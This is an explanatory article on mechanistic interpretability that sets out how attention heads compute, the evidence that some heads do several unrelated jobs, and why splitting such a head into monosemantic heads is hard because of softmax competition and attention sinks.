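# Splitting a Polysemantic Attention Head into Monosemantic Heads

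## What an attention head computes and what splitting one means

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, contain many attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Some heads do one recognisable job. Others do several unrelated jobs, which makes them hard to study because an explanation that fits the head on one kind of text fails on another. Splitting such a head means replacing it with several heads that each do one of its jobs and together produce the original head's output.

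The problem belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by taking them apart. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the field's ambitious goal as reading a network the way people read a computer program. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, posed the splitting problem in its present form and introduced a tool for viewing what heads do across large amounts of text. Several methods solve part of the problem, but no one appears to have published a full solution for a head in a real language model.

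### From tokens to a head's output

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector's length, $d_{\text{model}}$, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

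Two kinds of layer alternate. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, whose units are neurons) work on each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads that run in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices and works in four steps:

1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ at every position. Both are short vectors of length $d_{\text{head}}$.

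2. It gives each pair of positions a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Here $i$ is the position doing the reading and $j$ is any position up to and including $i$, since the model cannot look ahead.

3. It turns the scores for position $i$ into weights with the softmax function, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}$. These weights are all positive and sum to one. They make up the attention pattern.

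4. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at every position, averages the values using the weights $A_{ij}$, and multiplies the average by $W_O$ to get a vector that it adds to the residual stream at position $i$.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the four matrices matter only through two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The whole head then fits on one line:

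$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Their version omits the square root that appears in the usual formula, as given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The line also omits biases, layer normalisation (which rescales the stream before each layer reads it), and the mechanism that tells a head how far apart two tokens are. Biases and most of layer normalisation fold into the weights. Position is harder to fold in, because in many models it makes the score depend on distance as well as content.

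The head's QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head attends, and its OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes once it attends there. An induction head, for example, continues repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and the current token is "Harry", the head attends to "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains that the QK circuit matches a query for "the current token is Harry" with a key for "the previous token was Harry", and the OV circuit turns "this token is Potter" into "say Potter".

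Only the attention pattern depends nonlinearly on the residual stream, so with that pattern held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream. Apart from the attention weight, the head's contribution from position $j$ depends only on $x_j$, so two later tokens that attend equally strongly to the same earlier token receive the same contribution from it.

### Rank, and why the heads of a layer add up

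The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can read from or write to. $W_{OV}$ is a $d_{\text{model}}$ by $d_{\text{model}}$ matrix, but everything that goes through it must first fit into a value vector of length $d_{\text{head}}$, so its rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that each layer has 12 heads of dimension 64 in Pythia-160M and 32 heads of dimension 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. One head in the Llama model can therefore write to at most 128 independent directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

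The same limit holds for $W_{QK}$. We can write a score as a sum of at most $d_{\text{head}}$ terms, each the product of $x_i$'s component along one direction and $x_j$'s component along another. Real heads can have many more of these terms and output directions than a head with $d_{\text{head}} = 1$, which would have one of each.

The heads of one layer do not interact. Programmers usually implement a layer by stacking the heads' averaged values into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix, which hides this fact. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product becomes a plain sum:

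$$\text{layer output at } i = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}$$

where $r_i^h$ is head $h$'s average of its values. Later layers receive only this total. So if a set of new heads adds up to exactly what the old head wrote at every position, the rest of the model carries on as before, and no other weight has to change. If the new heads only come close, the error enters the residual stream and later layers may shrink it or amplify it.

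### Polysemantic heads and attention superposition

A behaviour is a recognisable pattern in which a head attends from one kind of token to another and writes a particular kind of information. A head is monosemantic if it has one behaviour and polysemantic if it has several unrelated ones. The main example in *HeadVis* is a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two halves of a year, the pieces of a long word, and successive line breaks.

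Whether a head's behaviours are "unrelated" can be a matter of judgement, because nobody has defined behaviour precisely enough to settle borderline cases. For example, Luger and colleagues also studied a head that helps to answer multiple-choice questions and found that it is active in sentiment classification and dialogue too, and that each task involves different internal features. They lean towards calling the head monosemantic, since in every case it copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they are not fully convinced.

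A job can also be spread across several heads. The general idea, superposition, came from work on other parts of the network. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it, a layer of dimension $n$ seems to represent many more than $n$ features. It can do so by letting the features overlap, which works well if few of them are active at once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed attention superposition, in which a layer implements more behaviours than it has heads by spreading behaviours over several heads. It also introduced the term "attentional feature" for the hypothetical basic unit, which might be one head, part of a head or a combination of heads.

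The evidence in that note came from small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams, rules of the form "A earlier, B now, so predict C", occurred more often than chance. The researchers picked rules that clash, meaning that several current tokens B attend back to the same A, but each should be followed by a different C. One head cannot follow two such rules without error, because what it writes depends only on A. When there were more clashing rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

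It is less certain whether large models do this. Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model, but there is indirect evidence. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained an approximation of an attention layer on an 18-layer model and found that it did clearly worse when they tied each feature to a single head. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces and report that the pieces in attention layers typically span several heads.

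### How a head can be polysemantic without superposition

He et al. define attention superposition to include both one unit spread across heads and several units inside one head, and they count known polysemantic heads as evidence for it. Luger et al. distinguish polysemanticity from superposition on the basis of rank.

An MLP neuron computes one number $a$ and adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. He and colleagues mention a neuron that fires on both Korean text and academic citations. In both cases the later layers receive a multiple of the same $w$, so telling the cases apart requires other information, normally the activity of other neurons. Luger and colleagues call this "superposition by definition".

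A head is different because $W_{OV}$ has many output directions. Imagine a head with two behaviours: closing brackets attend to the bracket that opened them, and surnames attend to the first name before them. Its OV circuit could be

$$W_{OV} = u_1 v_1^{\top} + u_2 v_2^{\top}$$

where $v_1$ picks out the type of an opening bracket and $v_2$ picks out the gender of a first name. When the head attends to a bracket, $x_j$ has a component along $v_1$ and none along $v_2$, so the head writes along $u_1$. When it attends to a name it writes along $u_2$. A later layer that cares about brackets reads $u_1$ and never notices the names. The head is polysemantic, yet no other head has to help anyone make sense of it.

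This works only within two limits. A head of dimension 64 has at most 64 independent output directions, so the outputs of more than 64 behaviours must overlap. The behaviours must also read different information, because two that read the same information from the same token are indistinguishable in the head's output. For example, Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models that had learned to continue both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". If a single head handles both, it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", since it copies the same information from "keep" whether "in" or "at" attends to it.

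The claim about neurons is a little too strong. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron that responded to three unrelated kinds of phrase. No other neuron fired to distinguish them, and the model used the rest of the residual stream to tell them apart. In a second model, the researchers removed the path that carries the residual stream around the MLP layer. They found a neuron that fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model predicted a sensible next token in each case from the strength of the activation alone. A neuron can evidently carry two meanings without other neurons firing to distinguish them, though such neurons may be rare, since both models had been under heavy pressure to keep few neurons active.

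Definitions of superposition also differ. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses the term only for features whose directions overlap. Under that definition, two features at right angles, each spread evenly over the same two neurons, would make both neurons polysemantic without any superposition. These differences don't weaken the point about heads, which requires only that $W_{OV}$ can keep two outputs apart.

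This distinction determines how much of a behaviour splitting can recover. A polysemantic head's weights contain everything there is to separate if the head does all of its jobs alone, but if it shares some of them, even a perfect split recovers only part of each shared job.

### The task

Interpretability researchers want to split attention heads because they already have something comparable for MLP layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a transcoder as a wide substitute layer that computes a sparse code from an MLP layer's input and reconstructs the layer's output from that code. A transcoder's features are often easier to interpret than neurons, and researchers use them to trace how a model reaches an answer. Luger and colleagues write that nobody knows how to do the analogous thing for attention layers.

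Transcoders are an imperfect template. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders and found that close to half of the active features in late layers nearly duplicate single neurons. The most active neurons, with a small trained correction, also preserved the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did. Full decomposition was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved substantially towards work with nearer-term uses in AI safety.

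The concrete request in *HeadVis* concerns a head like the one that handles years, long words and line breaks. Luger and colleagues would like someone to construct three new heads that isolate its behaviours from one another, and to show that their summed outputs replicate what the old head wrote. For $M$ new heads, replication means

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{j \le i} A^{(m)}_{ij}\, W^{(m)}_{OV}\, x_j \;\approx\; \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

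at every position of ordinary text. Isolation means that head $m$ writes something substantial only where behaviour $m$ occurs. Replication by itself is trivial. Three copies of the original head, each with its OV circuit divided by three, satisfy the equation exactly and separate nothing. Isolation by itself is also cheap, since one can build a head that responds only to years without matching what the original writes there. The difficulty is in getting both, and much of it comes from the softmax, which each new head has to apply to its own scores.

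The pieces could also take a form other than an attention head. Luger and colleagues expect an attentional feature to look roughly like a head, perhaps with a different dimension or a modified nonlinearity, and they worry that a piece with an arbitrary form might reproduce the output through a mechanism the model does not use.

Luger and colleagues ultimately want a procedure that can split any head automatically. In their example, a person had already identified the three behaviours. An automatic method would have to find the behaviours and determine how many there are, and it should leave a monosemantic head whole even if that head is active on many kinds of text. They add that splitting would be worth studying even while ignoring superposition. They have not established whether the head in their example shares its behaviours with other heads, so even a clean three-way split might recover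 only part of each behaviour.

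## Showing that a head has several jobs

Researchers usually name a head after what it does on one task, so a name like "induction head" is weak evidence that induction is all the head does. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) label heads by their role on a single prompt and do not expect the heads to play only that role on broader text. Showing that a head is polysemantic requires examining it on ordinary text, sorting what it does into behaviours, and checking that the model uses each of them.

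### The line-width head

The head that links years, long words and line breaks first turned up in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which examines how Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. For this task the model needs the width of the earlier lines, and it has features (directions in the residual stream that stand for something recognisable) that are active on newline tokens and track line width. The head sits in an early layer and helps to compute that width. It attends from each newline to the previous one and relies on character-counting heads in the layer before it.

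Luger and colleagues found the other two behaviours by looking at the head's attention on ordinary text. Haiku's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends from a later piece of a long word to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". They could assign most of the further examples they browsed to one of the three behaviours.

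Tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar vectors inside the head, in which case three apparent behaviours might really be one. Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most:

1. They collected the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest.

2. For each pair they recorded the query $q_i$, the key $k_j$ and the output $A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$. They call these the Q, K and O activations.

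3. They ran PCA on each of the three sets and coloured the points using simple rules about tokens. A pair counted as a year, for example, if the key was "1", the query was a three-digit number and the two were adjacent.

The rules made no use of the PCA, yet in all three plots the colours formed separate clusters within the first few components.

Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. An attention score depends only on the part of a key that lines up with some query, so keys can differ a lot in ways that have no effect on attention. Behaviours can also overlap in the first few components and separate only in later ones. Because the analysis starts from the largest outputs, it could miss anything the head does weakly.

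They also looked at why the head attends where it does. If the residual streams at two positions are roughly sums of features, $x_i \approx \sum_a \alpha_a f_a$ and $x_j \approx \sum_b \beta_b f_b$, then the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \;\approx\; \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a \beta_b \; f_a^{\top} W_{QK} f_b$$

When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cutoff, and neither the text examples nor the feature pairs had revealed it. The leading terms for years pair a query feature for the three-digit ending with a key feature for "1", which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. Anyone splitting the head would have to reproduce the cutoff, since a new head that attended from every three-digit ending would be wrong for 1987 to 1999.

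Luger and colleagues are "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic. They have good evidence for where the head attends and what it writes, but it does not establish that later layers use all three outputs. A behaviour that affects no prediction could be a by-product of training, and ruling that out requires intervening on the head.

### Intervening on one behaviour at a time

The obvious intervention is to ablate the head, or remove or neutralise it, and see which predictions get worse. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that ablating a whole head shows that the head matters but not which function it serves. One can identify the function by choosing inputs on which only one behaviour occurs and intervening only at the position where it occurs.

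In 2023, researchers showed that head 1.4 of attn-only-4l, a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP layers, has several jobs. They sampled 5,000 prompts of web text and code from the model's training data, which gave about 5 million rows of attention, one for each reading position. They sorted the rows automatically, assigning a row to a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of its attention. Most often the head attended to the last few tokens. It was also frequently inactive, attending to the markers at the start or end of the text. Tokens that a head attends to when it is inactive are called attention sinks.

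Many rows fitted no category, including about 87% of those on line breaks followed by three or seven spaces. The researchers think most of these rows show the head attending from one indentation to a deeper one, a behaviour they had not defined in advance.

For the causal test, they wrote code-like prompts where the head showed only one behaviour and the next token was obvious. At the position where the behaviour occurred, they replaced the head's attention pattern with one that put all its attention on the first token.

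| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Probability of correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to a deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had little effect. The model therefore relies on this head for at least three things, though probably less for the previous-token behaviour, where it still got most answers right. Since the prompts were handmade, the percentages don't measure how often the model depends on the head in ordinary text.

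In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured how much different behaviours contribute to the usefulness of one head in Pythia-1.4B. This head continues sequences, for example by raising the probability of "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday". They took 128 passages from a large training dataset, replaced the head's direct contribution to each prediction with its average contribution, and used explicit rules to sort the cases where the prediction got worse. Continuing a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. About a third came from three other behaviours: completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens, and predicting a later member of a sequence that is not the next one. The remaining 28.7% fitted none of the rules.

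Acronyms and sequences look like different jobs, but the four behaviours may not all be separate jobs. Gould and colleagues also found that the head's OV circuit favours later members of a sequence over earlier ones in general. Predicting "third" after "first" could therefore come from the same weights that predict "second".

### Every head in GPT-2 Small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated how common polysemantic heads are by inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's attention output into many features. Each feature $i$ has a direction made of one slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes:

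$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, they took the ten features with the highest share, read examples of text that activated each feature, and judged whether the ten belonged together. All ten seemed closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different tasks. Another eight heads had only one or two features that did not fit. Counting those heads as monosemantic too would lower the estimate to about 85%.

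They also tested one head, 10.2, without relying on the autoencoders. Its features had suggested that it both copies digits and completes web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated the layer's heads one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that ten features per head is a small number and that the ranking is imperfect. If one job dominates the top ten, a head with several jobs will look as if it has one, so they regard apparent monosemanticity as only weak evidence that a head has a single job. Their method also selects features that come mostly from a single head, so it misses jobs that several heads share.

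The researchers are more confident that a head with unrelated features has several jobs than that a head with related features has only one. But this judgment depends on whether the person making it notices what the features have in common. The ten features of head 8.1 each copy a different preposition, and the researchers suggest that the head has one job, moving prepositions. The ten features of head 5.10 each respond to a different subject matter and raise the probability of words related to it. The researchers labelled that head polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, though they granted that it could be called a general "context" head. The estimate that 90% of heads are polysemantic is too high if many heads resemble 5.10, and too low if many of the 14 candidates for having a single job have minor roles outside their top ten features.

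### One job that looks like many

The answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is a more detailed example of the same difficulty. Kamath and colleagues found the mechanism on a prompt that asks when the Second World War ended and offers three years to choose from. A "correct answer" feature is active on the right option, and a small group of heads attends to that option from the position where the model must answer. They steered the model's answer by weakening this feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

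On ordinary text, none of the examples that most activated the answer-selection head were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues repeated the earlier PCA and got one continuous cloud with no clusters. But the query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurs with the key feature for sentiment, so the head has many jobs, judging by its features.

Yet in every example the head copied what the model had marked as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. Luger and colleagues examined the head's weights to find out whether the head itself distinguishes between the tasks. A query $q$ gives two features $f_a$ and $f_b$ scores proportional to $q \cdot W_K f_a$ and $q \cdot W_K f_b$. Even if the features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, $W_K$ may map them to nearly the same direction. Any query that favours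 one then also favours the other, and the head cannot attend to them separately.

Luger and colleagues found that, after projection through the key weights, the features closest to "correct answer" were other features for relevant content, many of them unconnected with multiple-choice questions. They found the same pattern on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a years feature were all about years. These results are the best evidence that the answer-selection head has one job, but they cover only a handful of examples. Luger and colleagues also don't have a description of the head precise enough to check against every example.

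A head that seems to have several jobs may have only one that was described badly. Suppose someone calls a neuron a golden retriever detector and later learns that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The description was wrong, but the neuron still has one job.

Two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small are a similar case. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly requires several matching tokens before it continues a repeated passage, while head 5.5 usually needs only one. When they altered real passages with longer matches so that only one token still matched, the average attention that head 5.1 paid to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while for head 5.5 it was still 0.43. "Induction head" was too loose a description of head 5.1, but making it more precise doesn't give the head a second job. The 1986 cutoff is the same kind of correction.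 It is much harder to describe head 10.2 in a way that covers both digits and web addresses without simply listing them.

It is also possible to mistake several jobs for one, because a vague enough description will fit any set of behaviors. For example, "copies relevant information" describes almost every head. A broad description supports the view that a head has one job only if it also predicts where the head will not attend.

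### Choosing a first case

Luger and colleagues recommend heads like the line-width head as test cases for splitting. It is in an early layer, where one can often tell from the tokens alone why a head attends where it does. They found it without much searching and expect there are more like it.

Heads in middle layers are harder. In another of their examples, a head tends to attend from a place to things that do not belong with it. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country when one of them is foreign, and in 98% of cases the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that word from the name of a Zambian charity. When the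 researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. Splitting a head like this would be a poor first experiment, because if the new heads failed to match the original, nobody could tell whether the method was at fault or the list of behaviours was incomplete.

Most researchers will need a different head, since Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that HeadVis now covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Its search tool ranks heads by measures such as how strongly they perform induction. This narrows the list of candidates, but researchers still have to read the examples.

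The ideal candidate would have behaviours that are recognisable from tokens, form separate clusters, cover most of what the head does, and each affect the model's predictions. The line-width head meets the first three conditions, but Luger and colleagues don't report ablating it. Head 1.4's behaviours each affect predictions, but too many of its attention rows remain unclassified.

### Counting behaviours

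When a simple rule is used to count a head's behaviours, the count depends on the rule's settings. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) calls a head polysemantic if ablating it changes how the model handles more than one visual feature, such as colour and shape, by more than a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, more heads are classified as polysemantic. The rule would also include a head that performs one general operation on both colour and shape.

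Counting directions in a head's weights doesn't show that it has several jobs either. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. They report that "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in a sentence, contain several subfunctions along different directions. But the decomposition produces pieces at right angles to one another for any matrix, so this isn't evidence of separate jobs, and the subfunctions may all be parts of copying a name.

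Different reasons for attending to a token don't necessarily count as separate behaviours. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Two independent pairs of features raise the attention score for "Sue". One matches "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and the other matches the names of aunts and uncles with each other. Both pairs direct attention to "Sue", and the head copies that name in either case.

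For the purpose of splitting a head, the evidence so far suggests counting two behaviours as separate when they meet the following conditions:

- They differ in what the head attends to and in what it writes. Different cues that lead to the same output belong to one behaviour.

- The head's own weights keep them apart. If the weights map two groups of features to nearly the same directions, the head has one behaviour there, however different the text looks to a reader.

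- Each has a rule that predicts the head's attention on new text, including where it will not attend. Varying the input systematically, as Luger and colleagues did with years, is a good way to find errors in the rule.

- Blocking either one, at positions where it occurs alone, makes the model's predictions worse. Attention to a sink does not count as a behaviour.

The full list of behaviours should also leave little of the head's activity unexplained, and its length shouldn't depend on the size of the tool that produced it. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether size affected the count for their method of breaking up weights. The method always used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces when they allowed it between half and four times the usual number, whereas transcoders kept using more features as they got larger.

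Some cases remain debatable even with these conditions. In the line-width head, years and long words could be a single behaviour, since in both the head joins pieces of something the tokenizer has cut up. The evidence favours counting them as two, because they form separate clusters and the features closest to a years feature are all about years. If they are actually one behaviour, a three-way split could still reproduce the head's output exactly, but it would divide what is one mechanism in the original model.

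## Which parts of a head split exactly and which do not

Once researchers have listed a head's behaviours, its equations limit how they can divide the head. The head's output splits exactly among new heads. The attention scores also split, apart from some leftover terms. The attention pattern doesn't split, because softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores.

### Dividing what the head writes

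A projection is a matrix that keeps one part of a vector and discards the rest. Take $n$ projections $P_1, \dots, P_n$ that sum to the identity matrix, so that every vector is the sum of its $n$ parts. Then

$$W_{OV} = W_{OV}P_1 + W_{OV}P_2 + \dots + W_{OV}P_n$$

and if every new head uses the original attention pattern $A$, their outputs add up to the original output:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{n}\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}P_m\,x_j \;=\; \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

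This holds for every input and any choice of projections. For the imaginary head that handles brackets and surnames, $P_1$ can keep what the head reads along $v_1$ and remove what it reads along $v_2$, and $P_2$ can do the reverse. One new head then writes only bracket types and the other writes only the gender of first names, although both still attend to brackets and names. For a real head, finding projections that match the behaviours requires data as well as algebra.

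No projection of this kind can separate two behaviours that read the same information from the same token, as in the one-layer models that confuse "keep … in mind" with "keep … at bay". Splitting such a head would produce two heads with the same OV circuit, one attending to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at". Each new head would still have to raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay", since a faithful split reproduces the original head's mistakes.

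### Dividing the scores

The same trick works on the QK circuit, but projections now go on both sides, one for the query and one for the key. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score becomes

$$x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j \;=\; \sum_{m} x_i^{\top}P_m^{\top}W_{QK}P_m\,x_j \;+\; \sum_{m\ne l} x_i^{\top}P_m^{\top}W_{QK}P_l\,x_j$$

The first sum contains the matching terms, which pair each behaviour's queries with its own keys. The second contains the cross terms, which pair one behaviour's queries with another's keys. With three behaviours, there are three matching terms and six cross terms.

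One can drop cross terms that are close to zero. A large positive cross term between years and long words would mean that year endings also attend to the first pieces of long words, which would be a reason to doubt that these are two behaviours. A large negative one would mean that the head stops year endings from attending to those pieces, and a new head without that term would lose this suppression. Luger and colleagues found that the year features in the line-width head group closely, which suggests that there are no large positive cross terms but doesn't rule out negative ones.

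Even an exact split of the scores does not split the attention pattern. Softmax exponentiates each score, and $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, so adding scores multiplies weights, whereas the outputs of separate heads add. Each new head therefore has to apply softmax to its own scores, which causes one problem when the head's behaviour is absent and another when two behaviours are present at once.

### A new head with nothing to do

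Imagine a head reading from 100 positions. The target, the token that its behaviour calls for, has a score of 8. The first token has a score of 5, and the other 98 tokens have a score of 0. The head puts

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+e^5+98} \approx 0.924$$

of its attention on the target. Now add a second new head, built for a behaviour that does not occur here. In this head the target is just another token with a score of 0, so the head puts 0.600 of its attention on the first token and spreads the remaining 0.400 over the other 99 positions. The original head wrote nothing like this extra mixture.

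The obvious remedy is to raise the first token's score, which we can call the resting score. Raising it to 10 cuts the leak to 0.004. But if the new head has the same high resting score when its own behaviour occurs, the first token swamps the target:

| Situation | Target | First token | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present, resting score 5 | 0.924 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| No target, resting score 5 | none | 0.600 | 0.400 |
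| No target, resting score 10 | none | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Target present, resting score 10 | 0.119 | 0.877 | 0.004 |

With the target at 8, the resting score must therefore depend on the query. It should be high for queries that belong to other behaviours and low for queries that belong to the head's own behaviour. Heads can do this because the resting score is the dot product of the query with the first token's key. The first token cannot attend to any other token, so if every text begins with the same marker, its key never changes and the score depends only on the query.

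A query does not indicate whether a target exists. For example, a surname may have no first name before it, and the surname head would then leak 0.400. This is harmless because the original head leaks the same amount in that case. For each query, one new head should behave just as the original did, and the others should stay inactive. A head must also reproduce whatever the original writes for queries that belong to no behaviour, or the split will lose that output.

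One could instead double all of a new head's scores. A resting score of 5 becomes 10, a target at 8 becomes 16, and the head puts 0.998 of its attention on the target and leaks only 0.004 when there is no target. But doubling distorts weaker matches. A target with an original score of 6 should receive 0.621 of the attention but would receive 0.880.

### Why new heads need attention sinks

The weights in each softmax sum to one, so three new heads have three units of attention for every query where the original had one. If only one behaviour is present, the two surplus units must go somewhere that contributes almost nothing to the output, such as an attention sink.

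Trained models contain heads that work this way. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, comparing it to an "if-else" statement. The head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In the paper's example, the first token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head writes little when there is no apostrophe.

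Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a head cannot avoid an attention sink in at least one setting. In his task, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this with an error close to zero must put nearly all of its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. Attention elsewhere lands on ordinary tokens, so the output is close to zero only if the OV circuit ignores their content. But the model needs that content to compute the average at the trigger.

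The same reasoning suggests that a split is least vulnerable to leaks when the new head's OV circuit needs to read very little. A years head may only need to read that a token is "1", so its OV circuit can produce almost no output for most of the tokens its attention leaks onto. A head that copies arbitrary words can't filter out tokens this way, so it depends on its attention sink.

Projecting a head's queries can remove its sink by accident. If $P_m$ discards everything in a query, all scores become 0 and the head spreads its attention evenly over all 100 positions, which is worse than the 0.400 leak. How easily one can avoid this depends on where the resting score comes from. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, wrote out the score with its biases, the constant vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$ that GPT-2 adds to queries and keys:

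$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every key, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output. The third term raises some keys' scores more than others regardless of the query, and it is especially large for the first token. Setting $b_Q$ to zero in every layer reduced average attention to the first token in layers 4 to 11 from 0.563 to 0.251. Much of GPT-2's resting score therefore does not depend on the query's content, so projecting $x_i$ does not remove it. It also remains when the behaviour is present, so raising it further would overwhelm the target, as in the last row of the table.

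Many models have no query bias but still have attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to give that token a high score. In such a model, every new head must keep the part of the query that aligns with that key. Projections that sum to the identity would divide that part among the heads or give it all to one of them, so the split must copy it into each head separately.

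Some heads use another token as a sink besides the first. According to *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), inactive heads in Llama 2 7B tend to use both the start marker and the first delimiter, such as a full stop, while Llama 3.1 8B uses only the start marker on ordinary prose. Anyone splitting a head should check which tokens the original attends to when inactive before choosing a sink for the new ones.

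A different nonlinearity would make sinks unnecessary. Ran-Milo also showed that ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, can solve his task exactly without attending to the first token. Luger and colleagues allow a modified nonlinearity in an attentional feature, so ReLU is a legitimate option. But under softmax, raising one token's score lowers the other tokens' weights. ReLU removes this competition, which is sometimes part of what the original head computes.

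### When two behaviours compete

Suppose the same query now has two targets, one for each behaviour, both with a score of 8. The first token is still at 5 and the remaining 97 positions are at 0. The original head splits its attention between the targets, putting 0.480 on each. Two separate heads each match only their own target and put 0.924 on it. Both contributions are 1.92 times as large as in the original head, so the summed output is nearly double what it should be.

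No constant factor applied to the OV circuits works for both this case and the ordinary one. Halving both circuits would fix this case, but a lone target would then contribute only half of what it should.

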